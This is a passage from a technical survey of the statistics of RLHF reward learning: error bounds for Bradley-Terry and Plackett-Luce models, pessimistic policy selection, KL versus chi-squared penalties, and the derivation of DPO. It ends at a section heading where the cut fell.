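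Together, the slope and curvature limit how far the estimate can be from θ\*. The estimate has the lowest loss of any allowed θ, so its loss can't exceed that of θ\*. When θ moves away from θ\* by Δ, the slope can lower the loss by at most the size of the slope times ‖Δ‖, and the curvature raises it by at least a constant times γ‖Δ‖². The curvature term grows faster, so beyond a certain distance the loss is higher than at θ\*. The estimate must lie within that distance, which is roughly the size of the slope divided by γ.

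### When the answer is nearly certain

The factor γ can make the bound much worse. If G is the largest possible reward gap,

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing two responses whose rewards differ by G gives Fisher information p(1 − p) about that gap, where p is the probability that the labeler prefers the first response. The information is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and about 1/150 when the gap is 5.

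If people compare the same two responses repeatedly, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes 25/(p(1 − p)) comparisons in large samples.

| True reward gap | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3,760 |

When the gap is 5, the better response has a 51% chance of winning all of the first 100 comparisons. If it wins them all, an infinite gap fits the recorded choices best, and only the limit B keeps the estimate finite. Shah and colleagues prove that without such a limit, the worst-case error of any method is unbounded. Comparing a good summary with gibberish therefore shows which is better but gives little information about the size of the gap.

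*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as another clue to the size of the reward gap. It sorts comparisons by how quickly people answer, on the assumption that faster answers indicate stronger preferences. It then fits a Plackett-Luce model in which the ranked items are the comparisons, and each comparison's score is the reward gap between its winner and loser.

The lemma overstates how many more comparisons are needed when choices are nearly certain. It divides by γ² inside the square root, so raising the gap from 0 to 5 would multiply the required comparisons by about 1,400, whereas in the table the factor is 38. The proof allows each o_i − p_i to be as large as 1, but these terms are usually tiny when the better response nearly always wins. The lemma also uses the largest gap that L and B permit, even if few pairs in the data come close to it.

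The formula for γ in the main text's lemma also has a misprint. It uses LB for G, but G should be 2LB because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by that much. If LB is 2.5, the printed formula gives about 1/14 instead of 1/150. The appendix proof uses 2LB, as do the paper's theorem about split rankings and its theorem for nonlinear rewards when specialized to the linear case.

With realistic numbers, the bound is too loose for planning. Dividing the 0.15 from the GPT-2 example by γ = 1/150 gives about 22, which is more than the largest error that rewards of this size allow. A team can still learn from the lemma how the error changes with n and d, and that it should avoid labeling pairs with obvious answers.

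Shah and colleagues also compared choices with numerical ratings. Under their assumptions, the error falls at the same rate for both and differs only by a constant factor. Which format is better depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, so it was reasonable for Ziegler and colleagues to drop ratings when their labelers used the scale inconsistently.

### One ranking or many pairs

When a labeler ranks K responses, one way to fit θ is to maximize the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. Another, used by InstructGPT, is to split the ranking into pairs and apply the logistic loss to each.

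Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent, but pairs that share an item are not. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) describe the Plackett-Luce model as a race. Each item gets a random finishing time from an exponential distribution with mean e^(−reward), and the ranking is the order of finish. If A finishes early, it probably beats both B and C. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, A beats both 66.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% if the two results were independent. Pairs with no item in common are independent because they depend on different finishing times.

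Splitting rankings into pairs still recovers θ\* given enough data. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the average slope of the split loss is zero at θ\*. The dependence between pairs affects how much the slope varies from one dataset to another, but not its average. Zhu and colleagues prove that the split and full-ranking methods both converge at the rate √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

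Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of the full likelihood is probably loose, and the proof supports them. Their bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, which multiplies the bound by 16 for four responses and by 81 for nine, while the bound for split pairs doesn't depend on K. If these bounds reflected the actual error, splitting would be far better, and rankings would get less useful as they got longer. One factor of K² in the K⁴ comes from a crude limit on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The other comes from treating the noise in a ranking as if all its parts could be at their largest and add up. The split loss has the same K⁴ in its noise, but it adds up K(K − 1)/2 terms per ranking, so its curvature grows by the same proportion and the two cancel.

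(Both proofs also contain a slip at this step. They replace a matrix that acts in only d directions by one that acts in all nK(K − 1)/2, and the total noise over that many directions grows with n. Keeping the original matrix, as in the pairwise proof, repairs the argument and leads to the same bounds.)

By contrast, an earlier theorem by Hajek and colleagues gives an error bound for the full likelihood that falls as each person ranks more items. When m people each rank k items drawn at random from n, with k above 2, the bound is proportional to √(n² log n / (mk)). Hajek and colleagues also show that splitting the rankings into pairs is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the items are assigned at random.

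Zhu and colleagues compare the methods more precisely for large samples, where both estimates are normally distributed around θ\*. The full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance, as maximum likelihood generally does when the model is right. They give formulas for both variances but don't evaluate them, which can be done by hand if all K responses have the same reward and were drawn independently for each prompt. The table shows how many separate pairwise comparisons, each between two new responses, would give as much information about θ as one K-wise query.

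| What the fit uses | General formula | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce likelihood | 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs with no shared response | K/2, rounded down | 2 | 4 |
| Best response only | 2(1 − 1/K) | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry about as much information as 11 separate comparisons, or 12 with the better method. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses about 6% of the information for four responses and 12% for nine. When the rewards differ, the loss depends on which gap is being estimated. For responses A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0 and −1, splitting raises the variance of the estimated gap by 0.5% between A and B and by 9% between B and C.

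*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) objects that splitting a ranking into pairs discards its joint structure. That is true, but at these sizes a team would lose more by cutting its labeling budget by a fifth. Overconfidence is a more serious danger, because treating the 36 pairs as independent makes the reported standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.8.

Some statistical methods need independent comparisons. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) develops a test of whether two groups of people have different preferences, and the test's guarantees for rankings depend on this independence. The paper therefore breaks each ranking into pairs that share no item, which keeps only two of the six pairs from a ranking of four items.

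Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation. They drew three-dimensional features and a true θ at random, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted θ both ways. The error of both estimates shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four. This agrees with the theory, but the simulated labelers followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and a language model's features have far more than three dimensions.

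All of these figures overstate the value of long rankings if one person's judgments are linked in ways the model leaves out. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that K-wise queries can reduce the number of questions roughly in proportion to K, but warns that this may be an artifact of the Plackett-Luce model. A person shown several copies of item A and item B wouldn't judge each pair independently. People can also keep only a limited number of responses in mind. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine, but Shah and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both restrict their results to small K, citing advice from psychology to compare no more than seven options at once.

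### When labelers only name the best

Zhu and colleagues' theorems on K-wise comparisons assume complete rankings, so they don't cover the best-of-four choices used in 2019. Shah and colleagues had already analyzed choices of the best of several options, for items without features. They found that the squared error still falls as d/n and that the number of options changes only the constant factor.

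The last row of the table indicates the size of that constant. Naming the best of four equally good responses is worth 1.5 separate comparisons, and adding more responses never raises that value to 2. A complete ranking of the same four is worth about two and a half times as much as naming the best.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports a robotics experiment that fits this. Its algorithm learned rewards for simulated driving and for landing a spacecraft from 25 queries. Learning from rankings of three options worked as well as learning from the best pick out of five. By the formulas in the table, a ranking of three is worth 2.3 comparisons and a best pick out of five is worth 1.6, which suggests the rankings should have done somewhat better, though the responses in the experiment were not equally good.

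The softmax loss that Ziegler and colleagues used is the correct likelihood for this format. Another option is to split a best-of-K choice into K − 1 pairs, in which the winner beats each of the others. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) does this to estimate how often item i would beat item j. It takes the queries that included both items and in which one of them won, and computes the share that i won. Under the Plackett-Luce model, that share converges to the Bradley-Terry probability, regardless of which other items the queries included.

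However, splitting is not safe for every kind of partial ranking. Khetan and Oh, in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), explain that extracting every available pair from partial rankings and weighting the pairs equally can cause an error that remains even with unlimited data. Suppose labelers name only the worst of three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0 and −1. Under the Plackett-Luce model, A comes last 5.3% of the time and B 24.5% of the time. If we count each of these as a loss to the other two, A appears to beat B in 82% of the pairs we can observe, instead of the true 73%. From those pairs alone, we would estimate the gap between their rewards as about 1.5 instead of 1. Naming only the best response avoids this bias because the model builds rankings from the top down, and building them from the bottom up would give different probabilities.

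Statisticians still study this format. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) covers complete rankings, rankings of only the top few items, and single choices in one framework. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses single choices to construct ranges for an item's rank that are valid at any sample size. Unlike the bounds above, these ranges do not depend on constants that nobody has calculated.

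### Rewards that are not linear

A real reward model is a deep network, and its output is not a weighted sum of fixed features. For this case Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward changes smoothly with the parameters: its values are at most α₀, its gradient at most α₁ and its second derivative at most α₂. The bound becomes

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \left(\lambda + \frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma} + \alpha_1\alpha_2 B\right)B^2}$$

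where Σ now uses gradients of the reward gap in place of feature differences. The terms with α₂ don't shrink as n grows. With B = α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.01 and γ = 1/150, the square root never falls below 1.2, however many comparisons there are. The trouble is that the loss need not be convex any more, so the curvature argument only works up to a correction proportional to α₂. How to prove that the error vanishes was an open problem in their paper.

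This gap in the proof doesn't imply that the estimate stays wrong. They also show that with unlimited data the true parameters minimize the expected loss for nonlinear rewards too, even when rankings are split into pairs. But other parameters may reach the same minimum, and training may get stuck before reaching it. For reward models in which every layer is trained, the theory therefore supports the choice of loss function but doesn't establish how many comparisons are needed.

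### Sequences of actions and expert behavior

The pairwise result extends to robots and games, where people compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The reward of a trajectory is the sum over its H steps, so z_i becomes the difference between the summed features. The largest possible reward gap between two trajectories grows to 2HLB, and γ shrinks exponentially with trajectory length. If one step can change the gap by up to 0.5, γ is about 1/150 for 10 steps and 1/485,000,000 for 40. The published lemma doesn't show this because its formula for γ omits the term e^(2HLB), which appears in the proof. Short clips, like those Christiano and colleagues showed their labelers, partly avoid this problem.

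Zhu and colleagues also apply their method to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior instead of from comparisons. A standard approach, maximum entropy, assumes that the expert follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is equivalent to choosing the best of K options, where K is the number of possible trajectories, so the same proof applies. The resulting error bound was the first of its kind for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but it grows in proportion to K. Four actions at each of ten steps give about a million trajectories, so the bound is informative only for very small problems.

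### Which responses to compare

A team that chooses which items to compare, instead of taking the comparisons as given, can learn more from the same number of labels. Shah and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Suppose there are ten items of nearly equal quality and the team can collect 900 comparisons.

- Compare each item only with the next one in a line, 100 times per pair. Each gap has a standard error of 0.2, but the difference between the first and last items adds up nine gaps, so its standard error is 0.6.
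- Compare nine of the items with the tenth, 100 times each. The standard error for any two of the nine is 0.28.
- Compare all 45 pairs, 20 times each. The standard error for any two items is 0.2.

For d items, Shah and colleagues prove that the second and third designs reach the best possible total squared error, on the order of d²/n. The error is larger by at least a factor of d for the line, and also for a design with many comparisons inside each of two groups but only one pair connecting them. These results assume the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that under weaker assumptions, some sets of comparisons that connect all the items still don't reveal their order, even with unlimited data.

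When the reward depends on features, what counts is which directions the comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair for which

$$\sqrt{z^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z}$$

is largest. Suppose the existing comparisons give Σ the values 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for length, with nothing off the diagonal. If we ignore λ, a pair that differs by one unit in accuracy scores 1.05 and a pair that differs by one unit in length scores 3.16, so the second pair is the better question. The rule takes no account of how predictable the answer is. It could select a pair with an enormous gap, from which the labeler's choice would reveal little.

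In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) choose which groups of K responses labelers should compare. They use a D-optimal design, a standard statistical method that selects comparisons to minimize the volume of the region of plausible parameters. The usual algorithm, Frank-Wolfe, improves the design in small steps, searching every group at each step for the one that would help most. This is impractical for large sets, since 1,000 responses contain about 41 billion groups of four, so Thekumparampil and colleagues search only a random selection of groups at each step. They tested the method on synthetic data and public language datasets.

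## Choosing a policy from incomplete comparison data

Zhu and colleagues' error bound applies to the kinds of pairs that labelers compared, but a policy can choose other kinds of responses. It favors the response with the highest predicted reward, even if the comparisons provide almost no information about that response. A reward model can therefore fit the comparisons very well and still give a bad response the highest reward.

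Suppose responses A, B and C to one prompt have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Labelers compare A with B 10,000 times and C with B once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, C has no losses in the data, so the maximum likelihood estimate puts C as far above B as the limit on the rewards allows. The estimate for A is very close to 1, but C ranks first. Another 10,000 comparisons of A with B would make the estimate for A more accurate but leave C at the top.

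### A counterexample with four responses

Zhu and colleagues proved that this problem can affect the greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The example in their Theorem 3.9 has one prompt, four responses and three features, with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. In this example, the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1.

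| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The best response, a₄, does not appear in any comparison. Its only feature is the second one, and a₁ and a₂ differ only in that feature, so their comparisons can be used to estimate its weight. But only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about the first feature's weight. When a₂ wins that comparison, which happens 27% of the time, the fitted weight is positive instead of −1. Since a₁ has both features, its predicted reward is then higher than a₄'s, and the greedy policy chooses a₁, whose true reward is 1.0 lower.

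For large n, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27, well above the 0.1 in the theorem. The published proof assumes n > 500, although the theorem is stated for every n > 1. This gap looks harmless because a positive first weight puts a₁ or a₂ ahead of a₄ at any n, and the fitted weight is almost always positive once a₂ has won.

The theorem is consistent with the error bound. With the limit used here, the fitted first weight can reach about 1.4, an error of 2.4. Only one of the n comparisons involves that feature, so the mistake counts as only 2.4/√n in the weighted error, or 0.11 for 500 comparisons. As n grows, the weighted error approaches zero, but the policy doesn't improve.

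### Scoring a policy by its worst case

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyze is pessimistic maximum likelihood.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood, as before.
2. Build a confidence set of all the weights within a distance f of θ̂, measured by the weighted error. The error bound supplies an f for which the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Score each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set would give it.
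4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If φ_π is the average feature vector of a policy's responses, the score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\phi_\pi - v)\cdot\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

The first term is the estimated reward and the second is a deduction for uncertainty. The vector v is a reference point, and it matters a great deal. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.2, and another has 3.0, give or take 4. Their scores are 0.8 and −1.0, so the algorithm picks the first. The second response could be worth as much as 7, but the pessimistic algorithm gives up that possibility to avoid the risk of getting −1.

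Theorem 3.2 gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of the chosen policy is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^\star} - v)\big\|$$

where π\* is the best policy. The proof splits the loss into three differences, with true rewards J also measured relative to v:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

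The middle difference can't be positive, because the chosen policy has the highest score. The last can't be positive if the true weights are in the confidence set, because a policy's score is its lowest value under any weights in that set. The first difference is the amount by which the best policy's score falls below its true value, and it is at most twice that policy's deduction for uncertainty.

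The second factor in the theorem, the coverage term, concerns only the best policy, whereas a greedy policy needs good data on every response it might overrate. In the earlier example, 99 comparisons test accuracy and one tests length. If the best policy differs from the reference point by one unit of accuracy, the coverage term is about 1. If it differs by one unit of length, the term is 10, and the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons. The theorem also holds if we replace the best policy with any other on both sides of the inequality. So even if the data cover the best policy poorly, the chosen policy will not be much worse than any policy they cover well.

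### The reference point

Zhu and colleagues show why the reference point v is needed with an example of two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Because the responses share the first feature, comparing them provides information only about the second. Without v, the coverage term for the first response includes uncertainty about the shared feature's weight. The term is about 10 when λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches zero. If v is the second response's feature vector, the shared feature cancels and the term is at most 1.

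They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. This rule fails in their counterexample, where the most common response is a₂. When v is zero, as in their proof, a₃ has a score of zero, and a₄ scores higher once there are enough comparisons. The rule instead sets v to a₂'s feature vector, which makes a₃ and a₄ the uncertain responses. At any ordinary confidence level, the pessimistic policy then picks a₁ or a₂ every time, even when a₃ has won its comparison. That is worse than the greedy policy, which goes wrong 27% of the time.

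Theorem 3.2 still holds, but a₄'s coverage term is now about √n, so the guarantee does not improve as n grows. The data show that a₁ is better than a₂ and, by the same feature, that a₄ is better than a₃. Only one comparison links the two pairs, and v determines which pair gets the smaller uncertainty penalty. Pessimism prevents the policy from doing much worse than its reference point, but a team needs some other reason to think the reference point is good.

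A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. Theorem 3.10 states that, for large enough n, any method has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ. The proof uses many prompts, each with one response that labelers have often compared with a fallback and another that they have rarely compared with it. With Λ = 10, only 2% of the comparisons involve the second response. That response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the first, and no method can reliably tell which from the data.

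Zhu and colleagues also simulated the four-response problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running 100 trials at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the weighted error shrank, the greedy policy did not improve, and the pessimistic policy's loss fell toward zero. They presumably used a smaller confidence set than the theorem's. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the published formula gives f of about 2 at 500 comparisons, far too large for a₄ to overtake a₃.

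### Does the KL penalty provide pessimism?

This algorithm needs fixed features, so it can't be applied directly to a reward model in which every layer is trained. One substitute is to use the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, which reduced overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' experiments with language models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that standard practice may already provide some pessimism. InstructGPT's training keeps the policy close to the original model, and therefore to responses the data cover. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for doing this.

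The KL penalty discourages unfamiliar responses, but it grows much more slowly than the uncertainty about them. Suppose labelers judge 100,000 pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, and a new policy always gives the same response.

| Response's probability under the reference policy | Expected appearances in the data | Relative uncertainty about its reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
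| 1 in 10 | 20,000 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 100 | 11.5 |

From the first row to the last, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 100 and the KL divergence by a factor of 5. The penalty also stays the same regardless of the number of labels, unless someone changes β. If the labeled responses came from several models, as they did in the 2020 summarization work, closeness to the reference policy only roughly indicates what the data cover.

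Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL penalty is too weak. They propose measuring drift with

$$\mathcal{C}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which equals the chi-squared divergence between π and the reference policy ρ, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Suppose the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on π's responses is

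$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\text{error}| = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\frac{\pi}{\rho}\,|\text{error}|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}\;\varepsilon$$

So 𝒞 limits how much accuracy a reward model can lose when the policy changes. (The full argument uses reward gaps instead of rewards.) A penalty of β𝒞 on the policy is enough to offset this error, except for a remainder of ε²/(4β) that doesn't depend on the policy.

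The two measures grow at different rates in best-of-n sampling, where 𝒞 is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. Going from 16 samples to 64 raises the KL divergence from 1.8 to 3.2 nats but raises 𝒞 from about 8 to 32, so keeping the same limit on the error would take about four times as many comparisons. This agrees with the 2026 result of Aouad and colleagues that the divergence a team can allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

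### A problem that no KL penalty solves

Huang and colleagues prove that adjusting β doesn't solve the problem. Their example has two prompts, one of them risky. On the risky prompt, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time. It gives a good response with reward 1 and a bad response with reward 0 with probability 1/(2n) each, and the rest of its output is filler with reward 0. With n = 100 comparisons spread over both prompts, there is a 37% chance that neither rare response appears in the data for the risky prompt. There is then no way to tell from the comparisons which rare response is good, and Huang and colleagues assume in the proof that the fit mixes them up.

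On the easy prompt, the best response also makes up half of the reference policy's output, and it is better than the others by only 0.075 when n is 100. The table shows the policies the mixed-up reward produces at n = 100, calculated from the formulas for the optimal policies. The last column compares each policy's true reward, averaged over both prompts, with the average from always giving the safe response on the risky prompt and the best response on the easy prompt.

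| Penalty | Bad response on the risky prompt | Best response on the easy prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 60% | 68% | 0.16 |
| KL, β = 0.2 | 10% | 59% | 0.06 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, β = 0.03 | 8% | 79% | 0.03 |

A weak KL penalty lets the policy put too much probability on the bad response. A strong one prevents that, but also keeps the policy from making full use of the comparison data on the easy prompt. For this problem, β = 0.2 is close to the best setting for KL. As n grows, the loss under any KL penalty falls no faster than 1/log n in problems of this type, while the chi-squared penalty achieves 1/√n. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would halve the first rate and divide the second by 100.

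Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty more tightly limits how much the policy can favor an overrated response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With the chi-squared term added, the limit is 11 times.

### A trial on summaries

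Huang and colleagues built this penalty into χPO, a method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It changes one line of direct preference optimization, replacing log(π/ρ) with π/ρ + log(π/ρ). The method keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and the derivation does not hold there.

For a suitable β, they prove that the loss relative to any chosen policy π\* is at most on the order of

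$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here R is the range of the true rewards, V is an upper bound on the reward gaps that the policies imply, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. Unlike Theorem 3.2, this result doesn't require linear rewards, but it assumes that the set of policies includes the optimal one for the penalized true reward. The best β depends on the coverage of π\*, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from the data. The exponential factor makes the bound very loose when rewards vary widely.

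They compared χPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) on the TL;DR summaries, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the results against a fixed baseline, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
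| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With DPO's usual settings, in the first row, the difference is too small to be significant. When the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long, χPO's summaries worsen much less than DPO's, as the theory predicts. But the same β restrains χPO more than DPO, so part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty. On this evidence, a team that already tunes β carefully has little reason to expect better summaries from χPO. The experiment also used only one small model and no human judges.

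Even perfect tuning wouldn't help if labelers' choices didn't come from a single reward. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of the winning policy is no longer enough for general preferences, which may be cyclic. They construct two problems that produce indistinguishable data, so any algorithm must do badly on at least one of them.

### Training against an adversary

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) also optimize for the worst case, but without relying on fixed features. They use maximum likelihood to fit a reward from a general class, which can include rewards that depend on a whole trajectory. They then build a confidence set around the fitted reward and choose the policy with the best worst case over that set. They prove that the method can compete with any policy the data cover, using a number of comparisons that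 grows only polynomially.

They also prove that coverage is harder to achieve here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step. When labelers judge only whole trajectories, data that contains each step somewhere may not be enough. If the data-collecting policy agrees with the target policy half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million will match the target throughout. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can run the algorithm efficiently on a language model, because it has to search over every reward in the confidence set.

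Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the confidence set with a price for fitting the data badly. For each policy, an adversary picks the reward r that minimizes

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\big] + \text{loss}(r)$$

where y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a baseline policy, and the loss measures how badly r predicts the recorded choices. Training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary.

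In the example with A, B and C, let B be the baseline. The adversary can lower C's reward from 3 above B to 1 below it. This raises the total loss by only 1.3, because just one comparison contradicts the change. Lowering A's reward by 1, to B's level, would raise the loss by about 1,100. The adversary can therefore make C look bad but not A, and the policy learns to give A.

This search is still difficult, but it becomes simpler if the adversary chooses first and the policy second. The problem then reduces to direct preference optimization plus a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline's responses. This loss is easy to add to language model training, and the derivation gives a theoretical reason for using it.

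Huang and colleagues object that swapping the order in which the policy and the reward are chosen is valid only under a convexity condition, which neural networks don't satisfy. In their two-prompt problem, the original version succeeds but the simplified one fails. If a policy that gives the bad rare response is chosen first, the adversary can then pick a reward that scores that response low. If the adversary has to choose first, the policy is optimized for whatever reward it picked, and nothing penalizes the bad response. The supervised loss doesn't help, because it has the same value for both candidate policies. This example undermines the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the added loss is useless in practice.

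*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this approach, using comparisons of trajectories and general classes of models for both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. It allows any increasing function to link reward gaps to choice probabilities, including the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model.

### Smoothing the labels

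Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) returned to the problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, this time with a method that works for neural networks. After each update of the reward model during training, the algorithm also updates each comparison's label, using the current model's predicted probability for that comparison.

Suppose a response wins its only comparison, so its label is 1, and the reward model initially gives it a 0.5 chance of winning. One comparison among thousands hardly changes the model, so its prediction stays near 0.5. If each round moves the label a tenth of the way toward the prediction, the label falls to 0.56 after 20 rounds, and the model has little left to learn from the lucky win. For a pair that labelers have compared thousands of times, the model learns the true win frequency quickly, before the labels have changed much.

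The researchers say this method shares the insight behind pessimistic maximum likelihood, since it stops a few lucky wins from producing a very high reward. But it pulls the reward of a rarely compared response toward its starting value, not toward its worst case. In the four-response counterexample, if all the weights start at zero, a win for a₂ would still leave the first weight slightly above zero. This would rank a₁ above a₄, so a greedy policy would make the same mistake as before.

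## Direct preference methods and the value of fresh comparisons

χPO and the imitation loss of Liu and colleagues both add to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from the same penalized reward that Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. In theory, DPO leads to the same policy as training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Researchers have since debated whether this holds with limited data, and how much it helps to label responses from the newest policy.

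### From the reward to the loss

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Solving the formula for the optimal policy π\* for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the normalizing constant.
2. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\rho(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\rho(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

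3. Put the policy in training, π, in place of π\*, and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the usual logistic loss for a reward model, with β log(π/ρ) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. The method is practical because Z(x), a sum over every possible text, cancels.

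Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −38. Partway through training, the policy gives them −35 and −41. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371. At the start of training, when the two policies are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693.

The gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of β times σ(−margin). Here σ(−margin) is 0.31, down from 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.69 if the policy got the pair wrong by the same margin. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

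Rankings work the same way. If a labeler ranks K responses and s_k stands for the implicit reward of the one in place k, the Plackett-Luce loss is

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}\right], \qquad s_k = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x)}{\rho(y_k\mid x)}$$

### The first experiments

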